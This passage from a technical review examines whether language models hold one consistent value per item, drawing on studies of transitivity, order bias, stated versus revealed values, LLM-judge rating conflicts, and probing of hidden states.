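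Adding components to a mixture never worsens its fit to the same data, so a fairer test is to predict pairs left out of the fitting. Chawla and colleagues removed every comparison of a fifth of the pairs, fitted both the mixture and a single ordering to the rest, and predicted the missing win rates. They repeated this for each fifth. In most cases, the mixture did at least as well as the single ordering. Its advantage was largest for half-lives and moral dilemmas and small or absent for cities and jokes.

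Denver, the 19th largest US city, shows what one component of a mixture can look like on a factual question. In the mixture for DeepSeek-R1 14B, the dominant ordering places Denver 41st, while two others, with weights of 29% and 12%, place it third, nearly level with New York. Strong transitivity fails in 13.8% of the triples that include Denver, against an average of 5.7%. An appendix gives the overall failure rate for the same model and task as 42% rather than 5.7%, so the contrast between Denver and other cities is more trustworthy than the absolute figures.

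### Can unequal noise explain the failures?

The paper's abstract states that no single ordering can explain the inconsistencies under any monotone link function, meaning any rising curve that converts differences in value into win rates. This is true only if the noise is the same for every item. The null hypothesis in the appendix uses one curve for all pairs, so two pairs with the same difference in value must have the same win rate, even if the model has much more information about one pair of cities than the other. The single-ordering models in the prediction test have no item-specific variances either. Chawla and colleagues therefore reject a single ordering with equal noise, but they do not reject the kind of model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, which has a single ordering and a separate variance for each item.

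Their results suggest that something other than a mixture may be at work. In all eight combinations with a single component, strong transitivity still fails more than chance would explain when wording and order are fixed. For OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, the excess is 7.7 points, one of the five largest in the study. A single Bradley–Terry ordering satisfies strong transitivity, with or without coin flips, so the fitted mixture cannot account for these failures, though unequal noise might.

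The Denver result fits either explanation. If one city moves up and down while the others stay roughly in place, we can describe the result as several orderings or as one ordering with a very uncertain value for Denver. The cause could be a simple factual error, since DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before answering, and a wrong population figure in some of the samples would change Denver's position.

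Unequal noise can't explain every inconsistency, though. In one example from the moral dilemmas, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. Thurstone's formula cannot produce this cycle, whatever the means and variances. But 50 items form 19,600 triples, and the paper chose this one as an illustration, so we can't infer from it how common such cycles are.

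Two analyses of the existing data could settle most of this. The first is to count the triples in which majorities form a cycle and compare that count with the number expected from sampling error alone. The appendix mentions a statistic for weak transitivity, but the published table omits it. The second is to fit a single ordering in which each item has its own variance, and test whether it predicts the removed pairs as well as the mixture does. If majority cycles are no more common than chance and the predictions are equally good, several orderings aren't needed to explain the choices.

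A more specific test also uses Denver. If the model ranks Denver third in about 40% of its answers and 41st in the rest, Denver should beat both the 10th city and the 35th city about 40% of the time. If Denver instead has one value with normally distributed noise, it should beat the 35th city more often than the 10th.

### Gambles, moral principles and triage

Song and colleagues tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 on gambles that psychologists had used to test people. One set runs from a 7-in-24 chance of $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of $4.00, with the chance rising by 1 in 24 and the prize falling by 25 cents at each step. Such sets can produce cycles because a chooser may ignore the odds and take the larger prize when two gambles are adjacent, but consider the odds when the gambles are further apart.

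The experiment covered five sets of five gambles in six formats, with 60,000 choices in total. For each model, set and format, Song and colleagues tested two hypotheses, weak transitivity and a mixture of orderings, against one that allows any win rates. Only 11 of the 600 results gave substantial evidence against transitivity, with one against weak transitivity and ten against the mixture. All 11 came from chat or instruction-tuned versions, including seven from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six of the 11 occurred when the odds were percentages and the prizes had a dollar sign.

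A model can pass these tests even if its answers don't depend on the gambles. If it always answers "Gamble 1", each gamble wins half the time once the analyst pools the two orders in which the gambles are presented, and a mixture of orderings easily fits win rates of 50%. This may be one reason the mixture consistently gave the best description of the base models, which have had no training as assistants.

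Wasson and colleagues avoided sampling error by reading the probabilities of the two answers directly from the model's output. They gave five models pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing, each violating one of seven moral principles, and asked which was worse. In one set, a boy lays traps for stray cats and an ambassador jokes abroad about the stupidity of Americans. There were six such sets, in decreasing order of severity, and the researchers tested each model on every set in two orders, for a total of 60 tests. The models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, answered without written reasoning.

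In 36 of the 60 tests, the majority choices fitted a single ordering. This is far above chance, since only 0.24% of the possible patterns of winners among seven items fit a single ordering. In eight of these 36 tests, the model chose the higher-ranked item in every pair with a probability of at least 90%. Six of those eight tests were of GPT-5.2.

Only 13 of the 60 tests fitted a mixture of orderings. The Bradley–Terry model and Thurstone's formula with independent noise both imply that each choice comes from a randomly drawn ordering, so the other 47 tests rule out both of these models too, whatever the variances. However, the criterion is very strict. If A beats B 99.9% of the time and B beats C 99.9% of the time, A must beat C at least 99.8% of the time, so a rate of 99.7% fails.

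Pokharel and colleagues asked three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to decide which of two households was more vulnerable to homelessness, or which of two emergency patients should be seen first. The households came from records in St. Louis, and each had answered dozens of questions. The coefficients of consistency ranged from 0.79 to 0.93, or cycles in roughly 2% to 5% of triples. Llama was the most consistent model on all four data sets. Qwen was the least consistent on three of them, but its rankings agreed best between two runs. Part of the inconsistency arose because models sometimes named one case as the decision and then argued for the other. A second model had to extract the verdict from each answer.

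LLM judges show similar problems. Pokharel and colleagues report that *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found more violations of transitivity when the compared items were close in quality. Chawla and colleagues report that the same paper found that the judges' inconsistency makes rankings depend on the choice of baseline. Evaluators often rank chatbots by how frequently a judge prefers their answers to those of one fixed rival, the baseline. If each chatbot had one value and the noise were equal, the better of two chatbots would do at least as well as the other against any baseline. But even a perfectly consistent judge can produce a cycle in the overall win rates when results are pooled across prompts. This happens if it ranks three chatbots in a different one of Condorcet's three orders on each of three prompts.

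### What the order of the options can do

Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the cycles, in 26 of the 30 cases that Wasson and colleagues could compare. In eight of the 30, the choices fitted a single ranking when the options were presented in one order but not in the other. The researchers treat this as a sign that the models have no stable ranking, but a simpler cause could produce the same pattern.

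Suppose a model has one value for each of three items, 0 for X, 1 for Y and 2 for Z, and adds 1.5 to the log-odds of whichever item comes first. If the prompts always list the items alphabetically, the log-odds are 0.5 for X over Y, 0.5 for Y over Z and −0.5 for X over Z, so the choices form a cycle. If the prompts list them in reverse, the log-odds are 2.5 for Y over X, 2.5 for Z over Y and 3.5 for Z over X, so the choices fit one ordering. Averaging each pair's log-odds over both orders gives 1 for Y over X, 1 for Z over Y and 2 for Z over X, which are the differences between the items' values.

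A larger bonus would make the model always pick the first item. The model would then rank the items alphabetically in the first case and in reverse in the second, with no cycle in either. Grok's rankings of the fourth set are nearly reversed in this way. Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and the second least bad in the other.

Wasson and colleagues averaged the results over both the six sets of descriptions and the two orders, and four of the five models then fitted both a single ordering and a mixture. They call this an artefact of averaging, because for three of those four models the averaged ranking matched none of the twelve separate ones. Averaging over different descriptions can indeed produce a spurious ranking, but averaging over the two orders removes a known bias. The informative test would be to average the log-odds over the two orders within each set,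 and the published probabilities are sufficient to do this.

The same problem affects Chawla and colleagues' controls. Within each fixed-order condition, the item that is earlier in the list either always comes first in the prompt or always comes second, so a constant bonus can create failures of strong transitivity. The bonus cannot create them in the pooled data, because a win rate averaged over both orders still rises with the difference in value, but those data mix four wordings. A test that held the wording fixed and averaged over the two orders would avoid both problems. The appendix describes a version averaged over order, but the table of results covers only the fixed-order conditions.

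Mazeika and colleagues take order effects as a sign of indifference. GPT-4o always chose "A" between $3,000 and a car, whichever came first. In both orders, it chose the money when the sum was raised to $10,000 and the car when it was lowered to $1,000. Averaging over order also made the fitted values predict choices better across a wide range of models. A constant bonus for option "A" explains these observations equally well, since it decides the answer whenever the two items' values differ by less than the bonus. Averaging the log-odds over both orders would leave a margin of zero if the model were indifferent, but could reveal a small preference hidden by the bonus.

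### Why the results seem to disagree

| Experiment | Items | Order of the options | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | 500 varied outcomes | averaged | share of random triples with a cycle | below 1% in the largest models |
| Chawla and colleagues | 50 cities, isotopes, jokes or people | pooled, then fixed | strong transitivity with equal noise | fails in nearly all cases |
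| Song and colleagues | 5 similar gambles | pooled | weak transitivity; mixture | 11 failures in 600 results |
| Wasson and colleagues | 7 moral violations | fixed | no cycle in the whole set; mixture | 36 and 13 of 60 pass |
| Pokharel and colleagues | 325 to 698 households or patients | random for each pair | share of triples with a cycle | roughly 2% to 5% |

The criteria differ in strictness, so their failure rates can't be compared directly. A set of seven items contains 35 triples, and a single cycle makes the whole set fail. If each triple independently had a 1% chance of being a cycle, about 30% of sets would fail. The figure would be lower in practice because real cycles tend to occur together. Even so, the same behaviour can produce both a cycle rate of around 1% and a large share of failing sets. Strong transitivity is stricter still, because it can fail even when there are no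 cycles.

How often cycles appear depends just as much on how close the items are. Suppose Bradley–Terry holds exactly for 500 evenly spaced items and a model gives one sampled verdict per pair. About 1% of triples form cycles if the top item's margin over the bottom item is 20, and about 10% do if the margin is 5, even though each item has one fixed value in both cases. The outcomes in Mazeika and colleagues' study include asteroid strikes and pet parrots, so a random triple is usually easy to order. By contrast, nurses had assigned 275 of the 500 emergency patients to the same level of urgency. The finding about LLM judges and texts of similar quality also fits this pattern.

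Pokharel and colleagues conclude instead that the models' errors do not concentrate on close pairs. They prove that if adding items lengthens the scale without changing the spacing, the share of triples with cycles shrinks towards zero. In their data, the share stayed roughly constant as the number of items grew. But they varied the number of items by drawing random subsets from one pool. A random triple from a random subset is a random triple from the pool, so the expected share is constant however the errors are distributed. Their result is therefore not evidence against one value per item.

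How consistency changes with model size also depends on the criterion. A small model that is close to 50% on every pair has a cycle rate near 25%, the worst score in the first experiment, but it passes the mixture test on the gambles. Training that makes the model more decisive lowers its cycle rate but also makes it possible for it to fail the mixture test, which may be why only the chat and instruction-tuned versions of Llama failed. Larger models do not always have a single ordering. Gemma 4 31B needs fewer orderings than the older and smaller Gemma 3 12B for moral dilemmas, but three times as many for jokes.

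The meaning of an inconsistency depends on the type of item. Cities and half-lives have a correct order, so an inconsistency reveals an error about particular items. On moral dilemmas, two different orderings may each express a coherent view. Chawla and colleagues needed an effective 2.57 components to model the pooled votes of human participants. The largest group of participants tended to spare children and pregnant women, while the second largest tended to spare doctors and executives.

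### What choice data alone cannot decide

Pairwise choices do not always identify the orderings behind them. Suppose three items, A, B and C, each win half their comparisons with each of the others. The model may alternate between the ordering A, B, C and its reverse, or between B, A, C and its reverse, or it may have no ordering and choose at random. All three possibilities produce the same win rates, and collecting more answers to the same questions would not distinguish them. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their components lack independent validation, and propose looking for them in the models' written reasoning or internal activity.

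Neither consistent choices nor failures of transitivity settle whether a model gives each item a value. The model with values 0, 1 and 2 computes one value per item but still produces a cycle, because the order in which the items are mentioned affects its choice at a later stage. Averaging over the two orders can remove that effect, but other effects depend on which two items are compared and would remain.

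When a model compares the athlete, the executive and the old woman in pairs, it might judge each pair on whichever trait separates the two people most, such as age or profession, without computing a value for either. Or it might compute a value for each person, but give age more weight when the other person is old. The first process is direct comparison. The second compares two values, but they are not item values in the strict sense, because each person's value changes with the alternative. Both processes can produce exactly the same win rates for every pair, so only evidence from inside the network can distinguish them.

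## Whether choices follow the values a model states

Most models will state an item's value when asked, so we can check their choices against the values they state. If a model puts the Danube at 2,850 km in one run and the Nile at 6,650 km in another, it should pick the Nile when asked in a third run which is longer. The runs have to be separate because otherwise the stated lengths would be in the model's context when it compares the rivers.

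### What agreement and disagreement can show

A model's stated values can agree with its verdicts even if unrelated processes produce them. For example, if the stated lengths and the verdicts on which item is longer each order 90% of pairs correctly, and their errors are independent, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of pairs.

They can also disagree despite a shared source. Suppose the model has one internal length for each river but states it imprecisely, so that stated and internal differences between rivers have a correlation of $r$. If both kinds of difference are normally distributed around zero, they point the same way with probability

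$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi},$$

which is 86% for $r = 0.9$. An agreement rate in the eighties is therefore compatible with both stories.

Asking for a number can also change the hidden states that the number is supposed to measure. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, trained probes for four states, such as happy versus sad, in eight models, and asked the models to rate the same states from 0 to 9. Where ratings and probes were significantly and positively related, the probe explained 13.6% of the variation in ratings when read after the rating question, but only 2.0% when read before it. A question about the length of the last reply shifted the probed states as far as the rating question did. These are states of a conversation, not values of items, but a model might likewise work out a river's length only when asked.

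If a model's choices disagree with the values it states, at least one of three claims is false, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which. The claims are that the model has one value per item, that it states these values accurately, and that its choices depend only on them.

### Ten kinds of fact

Lehmann and colleagues ran the test on ten attributes: atomic number, building height, mountain elevation, river length, city population, country population, stadium capacity, university enrolment, pepper hotness and people's social media followings. They took up to 1,000 of the best-known entities for each attribute. To vary the difficulty, they paired each entity with one random partner from the lower half of the range and one from the upper half.

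The ten models came from the Llama, OLMo, Qwen and Mistral families and had 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each model compared every pair in twelve prompts. Three wordings asked for the larger item and three for the smaller, each with the items in both orders. Three other prompts asked for an item's value, and the researchers kept the answer in which the model was most confident.

The study used three measures. Pairwise accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct. Numerical accuracy is the share of pairs that the stated numbers put in the right order. Internal consistency is the share of verdicts that match the order of the stated numbers.

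Numerical accuracy was substantially higher than pairwise accuracy in every model. The smallest models' verdicts were barely better than chance. Larger models gave better verdicts, but their stated numbers were not always better. The numbers from Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B ordered more pairs correctly than those from much larger models. Better knowledge of the numbers therefore can't fully explain why larger models compare items more accurately.

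Some of the gap comes from how it was measured. When a reply contained several numbers, the software kept the one closest to the truth. The questions about a city's population asked for the metropolitan population, while the comparisons asked only which city had more people. Pairwise accuracy is also an average over all twelve prompts, including those asking for the smaller item, which most models handled worse.

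The order in which the items are mentioned matters most here. A model that always picks the first river must contradict its stated lengths in one of the two orders, even if its choice margins match those lengths perfectly. Lehmann and colleagues scored each order separately, so a bias toward the first item looks like a failure to use knowledge.

### Separating knowledge from surface cues

Lehmann and colleagues measured fame by page views. They measured word association using word embeddings, lists of numbers that place words with similar usage close together. They checked whether a name lay closer to words like "longest" or "shortest". This cue wrongly ranks the Mystic River (113 km) as longer than the Bega River (256 km).

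The more famous item was larger in 61% of river pairs and 68% of country pairs. It was larger in only 24% of element pairs, because familiar elements, such as hydrogen and carbon, tend to be light.

To separate the cues from knowledge, the researchers built a balanced subset. They recorded four things about each question: whether the larger item was the more famous one, whether it came first, whether word association favoured it, and whether the model's stated numbers put the pair in the right order. These yield 16 combinations, and the subset contains equally many questions of each. Within it, fame favours the right answer exactly half the time, whatever the other three do. The effect of each feature is a risk ratio,

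$$RR = \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{feature favours the right answer})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{feature does not})}.$$

A ratio of 2 could mean that a model is correct 80% of the time in one case and 40% in the other. Order was the strongest cue in every model, with a ratio of almost 2 in Qwen3 1.7B. The ratios were about 1.1 to 1.25 for fame and 1.05 to 1.15 for word association. The ratio for the stated numbers grew with model size and reached about 1.5 in the largest models. In most small and mid-sized models, order mattered more than whether the stated numbers were right.

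The evidence on name order is the most reliable, because the researchers could swap the two names and change nothing else. They could not vary a model's knowledge in isolation. A model's stated numbers are more likely to be wrong when two rivers are obscure or similar in length, and such pairs are hard to compare by any method, so a ratio of 1.5 may partly reflect easier questions. The effects of fame and word association are small enough that a fairly weak unmeasured influence could explain them.

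### Predicting verdicts from cues alone

Lehmann and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression, a formula that turns weighted cues into a probability, to predict each model's choices. It used only fame and word association, plus a constant that could capture a preference for the first or second item. On average it predicted 59% of the choices of Llama 3 1B, 70% of those of OLMo 2 7B and 65% of those of Qwen3 32B. It predicted more choices than the stated numbers did in the smallest models, but usually fewer in larger ones.

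This comparison favours the cues. The researchers fitted the regression to the model's choices, so the regression could learn a bias towards the first item, but their predictions from the stated numbers didn't allow for that bias. The cues can also predict choices that the model makes from knowledge. For atomic numbers, the regression predicted 75% of Qwen3 32B's choices, but it would have done about as well on a model that knew the periodic table, because the less famous element has the higher atomic number in 76% of pairs.

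The two predictions divide the verdicts into four cases.

| Case | Verdict matches stated numbers | Verdict matches cue regression | Interpretation by Lehmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | numerical knowledge |
| 2 | yes | yes | either |
| 3 | no | yes | surface cues |
| 4 | no | no | unexplained |

Small models such as Llama 3 1B and OLMo 2 1B had more verdicts in case 3 than in case 1, while large models had more in case 1. Verdicts in case 1 were mostly right, and those in case 3 were mostly wrong. Case 4 was rare in most models, and the paper treats this as evidence that numbers and cues explain nearly all verdicts. But when the two predictions differ, any verdict must match one of them, so case 4 is possible only when they agree. If they differ on half the pairs, a model that answers at random still has only a quarter of its verdicts in case 4.

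To learn more about case 2, the researchers reversed the order of the two names. Almost every model kept its choice in about 30% of these questions, even though the regression now predicted the opposite, so order had not decided those answers. Small and mid-sized models often switched their choice when the order changed.

### Two strategies or one weighted sum?

Lehmann and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at using their stated numbers when these are reliable and cues when they are not. In the 32-billion-parameter models, the gap between the two stated numbers was about 0.79 standard deviations wider in case 1 than in case 3. In the 1-billion-parameter models, the difference was only 0.04. Large models' stated numbers also tended to be more accurate, and to vary less between wordings, in case 1.

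A model could produce much of this pattern without choosing a strategy. Suppose it always adds 2 to a river's log-odds of being chosen for each doubling in length, and 1 if the river is listed first. A river twice as long as its rival then wins when listed second, with log-odds of 2 − 1 = 1, while a river only 20% longer loses when listed second, with log-odds of about 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The first verdict falls in case 1, and the second falls in case 3 if the regression has learned to favour the first item, although the same rule produced both. Larger models might differ only in giving length more weight relative to order, and in reducing the effect of the length difference when they have little information about a river.

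Comparisons of written quantities are a sharper test, because the model doesn't have to remember anything. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two quantities, such as 110 cm and 1.2 m, was larger. They then tried to predict how strongly the model favoured one answer, fitting separate weights for each explanation.

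When Qwen3 4B Base compared metric lengths, the two lengths on a common scale explained 69% of the variation on new examples. Two simpler cues, which quantity has the larger number and which has the larger unit, explained 82%. When the longer length was less than about 1.6 times the shorter, the lengths explained 4% and the cues explained 76%. Letting the regression weight number and unit differently, in case the model converted units badly, raised the share explained by the lengths from 4% to only 6%.

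This is evidence for direct comparison, because whether 110 is larger than 1.2 depends on both numbers, and a value computed for one quantity alone can't contain the answer. The model behaves rather like the apartment hunter who compares two apartments one dimension at a time. It may not compare rivers that way, since a river's name doesn't include a number and a unit.

### Letting the model write first

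Lehmann and colleagues repeated their comparisons with three Qwen3 models that could write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning before answering. Pairwise accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points, and internal consistency rose by almost as much. In the balanced subset, all three surface cues had negligible effects on the two larger models, but order remained decisive for the smallest.

Consistency stayed well below 100%, partly because the model's reasoning could use different numbers from those it gave when asked directly. For example, Qwen3 32B gave lengths of 120 km for the Breg and 76 km for the Krka when asked directly. When it reasoned about which was shorter, it wrote about 30 km for the Breg and 70 km for the Krka, and answered the Breg. This was correct, since the Breg is 49 km long and the Krka 73 km, but it counts as a conflict because the Krka is shorter by the lengths the model gave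 directly. In other cases, the model seemed to choose an answer first and then produce numbers to support it.

Even when reasoning makes verdicts match stated values, it changes the process being studied. Once a model has written "30 km" and "70 km", it can compare the two numbers in its text, just as if a user had supplied them. A model could do this perfectly and still rely on the items' order or fame when it has to answer immediately. The gain in consistency is therefore evidence that the model can use values it has written down, but it is very weak evidence that the model computes values when it writes nothing.

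### Ratings and verdicts on texts

There is no official measure of how good an essay or chatbot reply is, so a judge's ratings can be compared only with other judgments. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had LLM judges rate replies from 1 to 5 and also compare them in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. If the two orders gave different winners, they recorded a tie. They counted a conflict when the higher-rated reply did not win, and also when one of two equally rated replies won.

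They then asked for ratings on a 100-point scale and averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge assigned to it. The table shows the share of pairs in conflict.

| Judge | Single rating, 5-point scale | Weighted average, 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 37% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 23% |

A coarse rating scale produces conflicts by itself. If ratings were independent and spread evenly over five levels, a fifth of all pairs would have equal ratings, and each would count as a conflict unless the comparison was also a tie. A finer scale removes most equal ratings, but then a tied comparison conflicts with even a tiny difference in rating. Neither column measures how often the lower-rated reply won.

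Other evidence confirms that a judge model's most likely rating leaves out information about preference that its probabilities contain. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that the most likely score on a nine-point scale was the same for both replies in 17% of GPT-4o's pairs and 35% of Llama 3.1 8B's. Among these tied pairs, the average score, weighted by the model's probabilities, agreed with the human preference about 70% of the time.

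*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* compared the two methods on fear of immigration in survey answers, negativity in campaign advertisements and grandstanding in the US Congress. Single ratings clustered on a few numbers; Llama 3.3 70B, for example, gave most advertisements a 1 or an 8 out of 9. But weighted ratings, with five worked examples in the prompt, matched human rankings at least as well as scales fitted to the same model's pairwise comparisons. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the correlation with the human ranking of advertisements was 0.92 for weighted ratings and 0.87 for the pairwise scale.

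Similar accuracy doesn't show that ratings and verdicts come from the same value. On advertisements, the model's two rankings, one from ratings and one from verdicts, correlated at 0.92 and 0.87 with a third, so they must correlate at 0.61 or more with each other and can't be very different. On grandstanding, the correlations were only 0.66 and 0.56, which would be possible even if the two rankings were unrelated.

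Conflicts also arise because many texts are close in quality. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. On a ten-point scale, the two answers' ratings differed by an average of 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, yet on most questions the judge picked the same winner in over 90% of trials. Yagubyan concludes that forced choices overstate differences in quality. However, the answers averaged more than 9 out of 10, which left little room for ratings to differ, and even a small difference can decide a comparison reliably. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that close pairs account for most of the measured inconsistency but often matter least for recovering the overall ranking.

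Written reasoning doesn't reliably help. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that writing a short explanation before the score made the judge's probabilities more concentrated, and that the weighted ratings were more accurate without it in 30 of 40 comparisons. But small judges often needed the explanation when choosing directly between two texts. *TrustJudge* reports that a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the output of a reasoning model had conflicts in 59% of pairs, compared with 30% for the ordinary version. The paper suggests that training on mathematics had damaged that version's ability to judge, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

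### Ratings and choices over tasks and money

Ratings can predict preferences between tasks. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rate their motivation to do various tasks from 0 to 100 and, in separate sessions, to choose one of two tasks to carry out. When a model made the same choice twice, its rating for the chosen task was 12 points higher on average than its rating for the other. When its choice changed, the two ratings did not differ significantly. A single value for each task would explain both results, but so would a simpler cue, the type of task, which a model could follow in both its ratings and its choices without computing a value for each task. The type of task accounted for 68% of the variation in ratings, with coding tasks rated high and tasks like counting to a billion rated low.

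How well two sets of preferences match also depends on which answers the researcher allows. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared the values that models endorse in the abstract, such as truthfulness over privacy, with those they favour in concrete dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7 when the abstract questions also allowed "equal" or "depends". When the dilemmas allowed these answers too, the correlation fell to around zero or below in many models because they made so few definite choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities that predicted 94% of new choices between outcomes, but it reported a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour. Both studies infer values from choices rather than from ratings of single items, so they test whether preferences carry over between settings.

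Ratings can be compared with choices more exactly when the outcomes are amounts of money. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models to rate how they would feel about winning or losing between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). The models also chose between sure amounts and gambles with two equally likely outcomes.

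When nine chat models rated each outcome in a separate prompt, their ratings rose steeply for small amounts and then levelled off. The researchers fitted curves in which the strength of the rated feeling is proportional to the amount raised to a power $\rho$, and the fitted values of $\rho$ ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. At $\rho = 0.2$, a gain ten times as large is rated only 1.6 times as good. Eight of the nine models also gave gains more weight than losses of the same size, whereas people in a similar experiment gave the two about equal weight.

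These ratings do not explain the choices. Gemini 3 Flash was one of five models that took a gamble in at least 94% of trials when it was worth more on average than the sure option, and in at most 10% when it was worth less. Yet Gemini rated gains of £2 or less at about +38 on average and losses of £6 or more at about −26. If it valued a gamble by averaging these ratings, it would accept an even chance of winning £3 or losing £6, which loses £1.50 on average.

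Curved ratings are consistent with simple comparisons, because a model that rates £12 only slightly above £10 still ranks it higher. The mismatch appears with gambles because the chooser has to weigh the size of a possible gain against the size of a possible loss.

The ratings also changed with context. When two of the models rated all the outcomes in one prompt, the powers rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, so the ratings were nearly proportional to the amounts. The extra weight on gains disappeared in one model and reversed in the other. Marks and Vollberg point out that a choice always includes something to compare with, so the mismatch between isolated ratings and choices doesn't prove that they draw on separate values. The models may have changed how they valued the money, or only how they spread fixed values over the rating scale. Formulas based on the models' own ratings did not reliably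 predict choices better than formulas based on the amounts of money.

### Which mismatches count against the value-first account

A mismatch between a model's choices and its stated values counts against the value-first account only if it shows that something other than the items' values determines the comparison. The strongest such result here comes from Sasaki and colleagues. When two quantities are nearly equal, comparing their numbers and units separately predicts the model's answers far better than any of the single values they tried assigning to each quantity. This result applies to written quantities with units.

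The small models' results in Lehmann and colleagues' experiment are weaker evidence against the account. These models often stated numbers that ordered a pair correctly and still gave the wrong answer, in line with the rivers' order or fame. If they compute lengths at all when comparing rivers, those lengths barely affect the answer. The larger models' results refute only the claim that the answer depends only on the two values, since a bonus for the first river would also produce conflicts on close pairs.

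The conflicts between an LLM judge's ratings and verdicts, like the ratings of gains and losses, are evidence only against the claim that a model uses one value for every output. A judge might compute a precise value for each of two essays and pick the better one, yet rate both 4 out of 5. Or it might compute a value only when asked for a rating, and compare the essays directly when asked for a verdict. Both methods could produce the same ratings and verdicts, so telling them apart requires examining the judge's hidden states during the comparison.

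## Reading item values from hidden states

Researchers can use a probe to look for item values while a model reads or compares items, without asking the model to state anything. But a few ordinary study design choices can make a probe succeed on almost any model.

### The steps of a probing study

Suppose researchers want to find out whether a model represents the length of each river it compares. They run the model on many questions and save the hidden state at one token and one layer. Stacking these states gives a matrix $H$ with one row per question. To train a linear probe for the lengths $x$, they look for the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

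$$\lVert \log_2 x - Hw - b \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2.$$

The first term is the squared error in the logarithm of the length, so an error by a factor of two counts equally for short and long rivers. The second term penalizes large weights, which helps the probe work on rivers outside its training data. To predict a verdict instead, researchers fit a logistic regression to the same hidden states.

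The choice of token limits what a probe can find. In "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?", the state at "Danube" can't depend on the Nile, so anything a probe finds there is about the Danube alone. The state at the final token may contain both lengths, their difference and the answer. Researchers usually train a separate probe for each layer. They should pick the best layer on one set of held-out questions and report its accuracy on another, because the best of thirty layers will score misleadingly high on the questions used to pick it.

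They also have to split the data by river, not by question. A hidden state contains thousands of numbers, so a linear probe can usually fit any values to a few hundred items. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, trained probes on 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000, using hidden states with 4,096 dimensions. The probes explained all of the variation at every layer, but they could have done the same with 26 random labels. If a study splits its questions at random, the Danube will appear in both training and test questions, and the probe can memorise a number for it. Holding out whole rivers prevents this. Holding out a whole topic, such as training on European rivers and testing on African ones, also tests whether the probe has found something more general than a regional pattern.

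Several baselines help rule out other explanations. The simplest is to shuffle the lengths among the rivers and repeat the procedure, which should reduce accuracy on new rivers to chance. The control task from Hewitt and Liang (2019) gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe that learns these labels can memorise words, so its success on the real task is weaker evidence that the hidden states encode length.

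Another baseline uses a separate text encoder, a model that turns text into lists of numbers but did not make the comparisons. If a probe works equally well on the encoder's numbers, it may be detecting only what the text is about, rather than anything specific to the model under study. This baseline matters most for preferences, because the meaning of a description like "an asteroid hits the Earth" is enough to predict that few people would choose it.

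### Value, difference or verdict

The value-first account requires a model to hold information about each item's value in some form, so it would be strong evidence against the account if no probe of any kind could recover a river's length. Recovering the length is much weaker evidence for the account, because a model may store lengths without using them.

A probe for the difference between two lengths has to read a state that comes after both rivers have been mentioned. The value-first account predicts that such a probe will work, and so does the kind of direct comparison that adds up weighted differences between facts.

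When the model answers correctly, a probe can read the verdict from the hidden states under every account of how the model compares items, because the model produces its answer from these states. A probe trained on the model's own answers will succeed near the last layer of any model. If researchers train it on the correct answers instead, it may be right where the model is wrong, and these cases show that information failed to reach the output.

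Neither a difference probe nor a verdict probe proves that the model made the comparison. If the final state contains both lengths, a linear probe can subtract them itself, as with the composers' lifespans.

### Numbers in mixed notation

In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) trained all three kinds of probe on seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The task in each question was to pick the larger of two numbers, one in ordinary notation and the other in scientific notation, such as 580 and 5.7 × 10². They used 8,000 questions for training, 1,600 for choosing settings and 1,600 for testing. The magnitude probes read the hidden state at the last token of each number, while the difference and verdict probes read it at the last token of the prompt. The difference probes predicted $\log_2(a/b)$ for numbers $a$ and $b$.

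On synthetic questions, one linear probe at the best layer of Mistral 7B recovered numbers in both notations with a median error of about 2.3% and explained more than 99.8% of the variation in their logarithms. On numbers in scientific papers, the median error was 19% and the probe explained 51% of the variation. Yuchi and colleagues attribute the lower error on the synthetic questions to overfitting to a very specific prompt format.

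The 99.8% does not show that the probe can order close pairs. The numbers had between two and nine digits. If they were spread evenly within each length, a probe that detected only the number of digits would already explain about 99% of the variation. But that probe could not tell which number in a pair was larger, because both always had the same number of digits. Even an $R^2$ of 0.998 allows a root-mean-square error of about 27%, which is easily enough to reverse a close pair.

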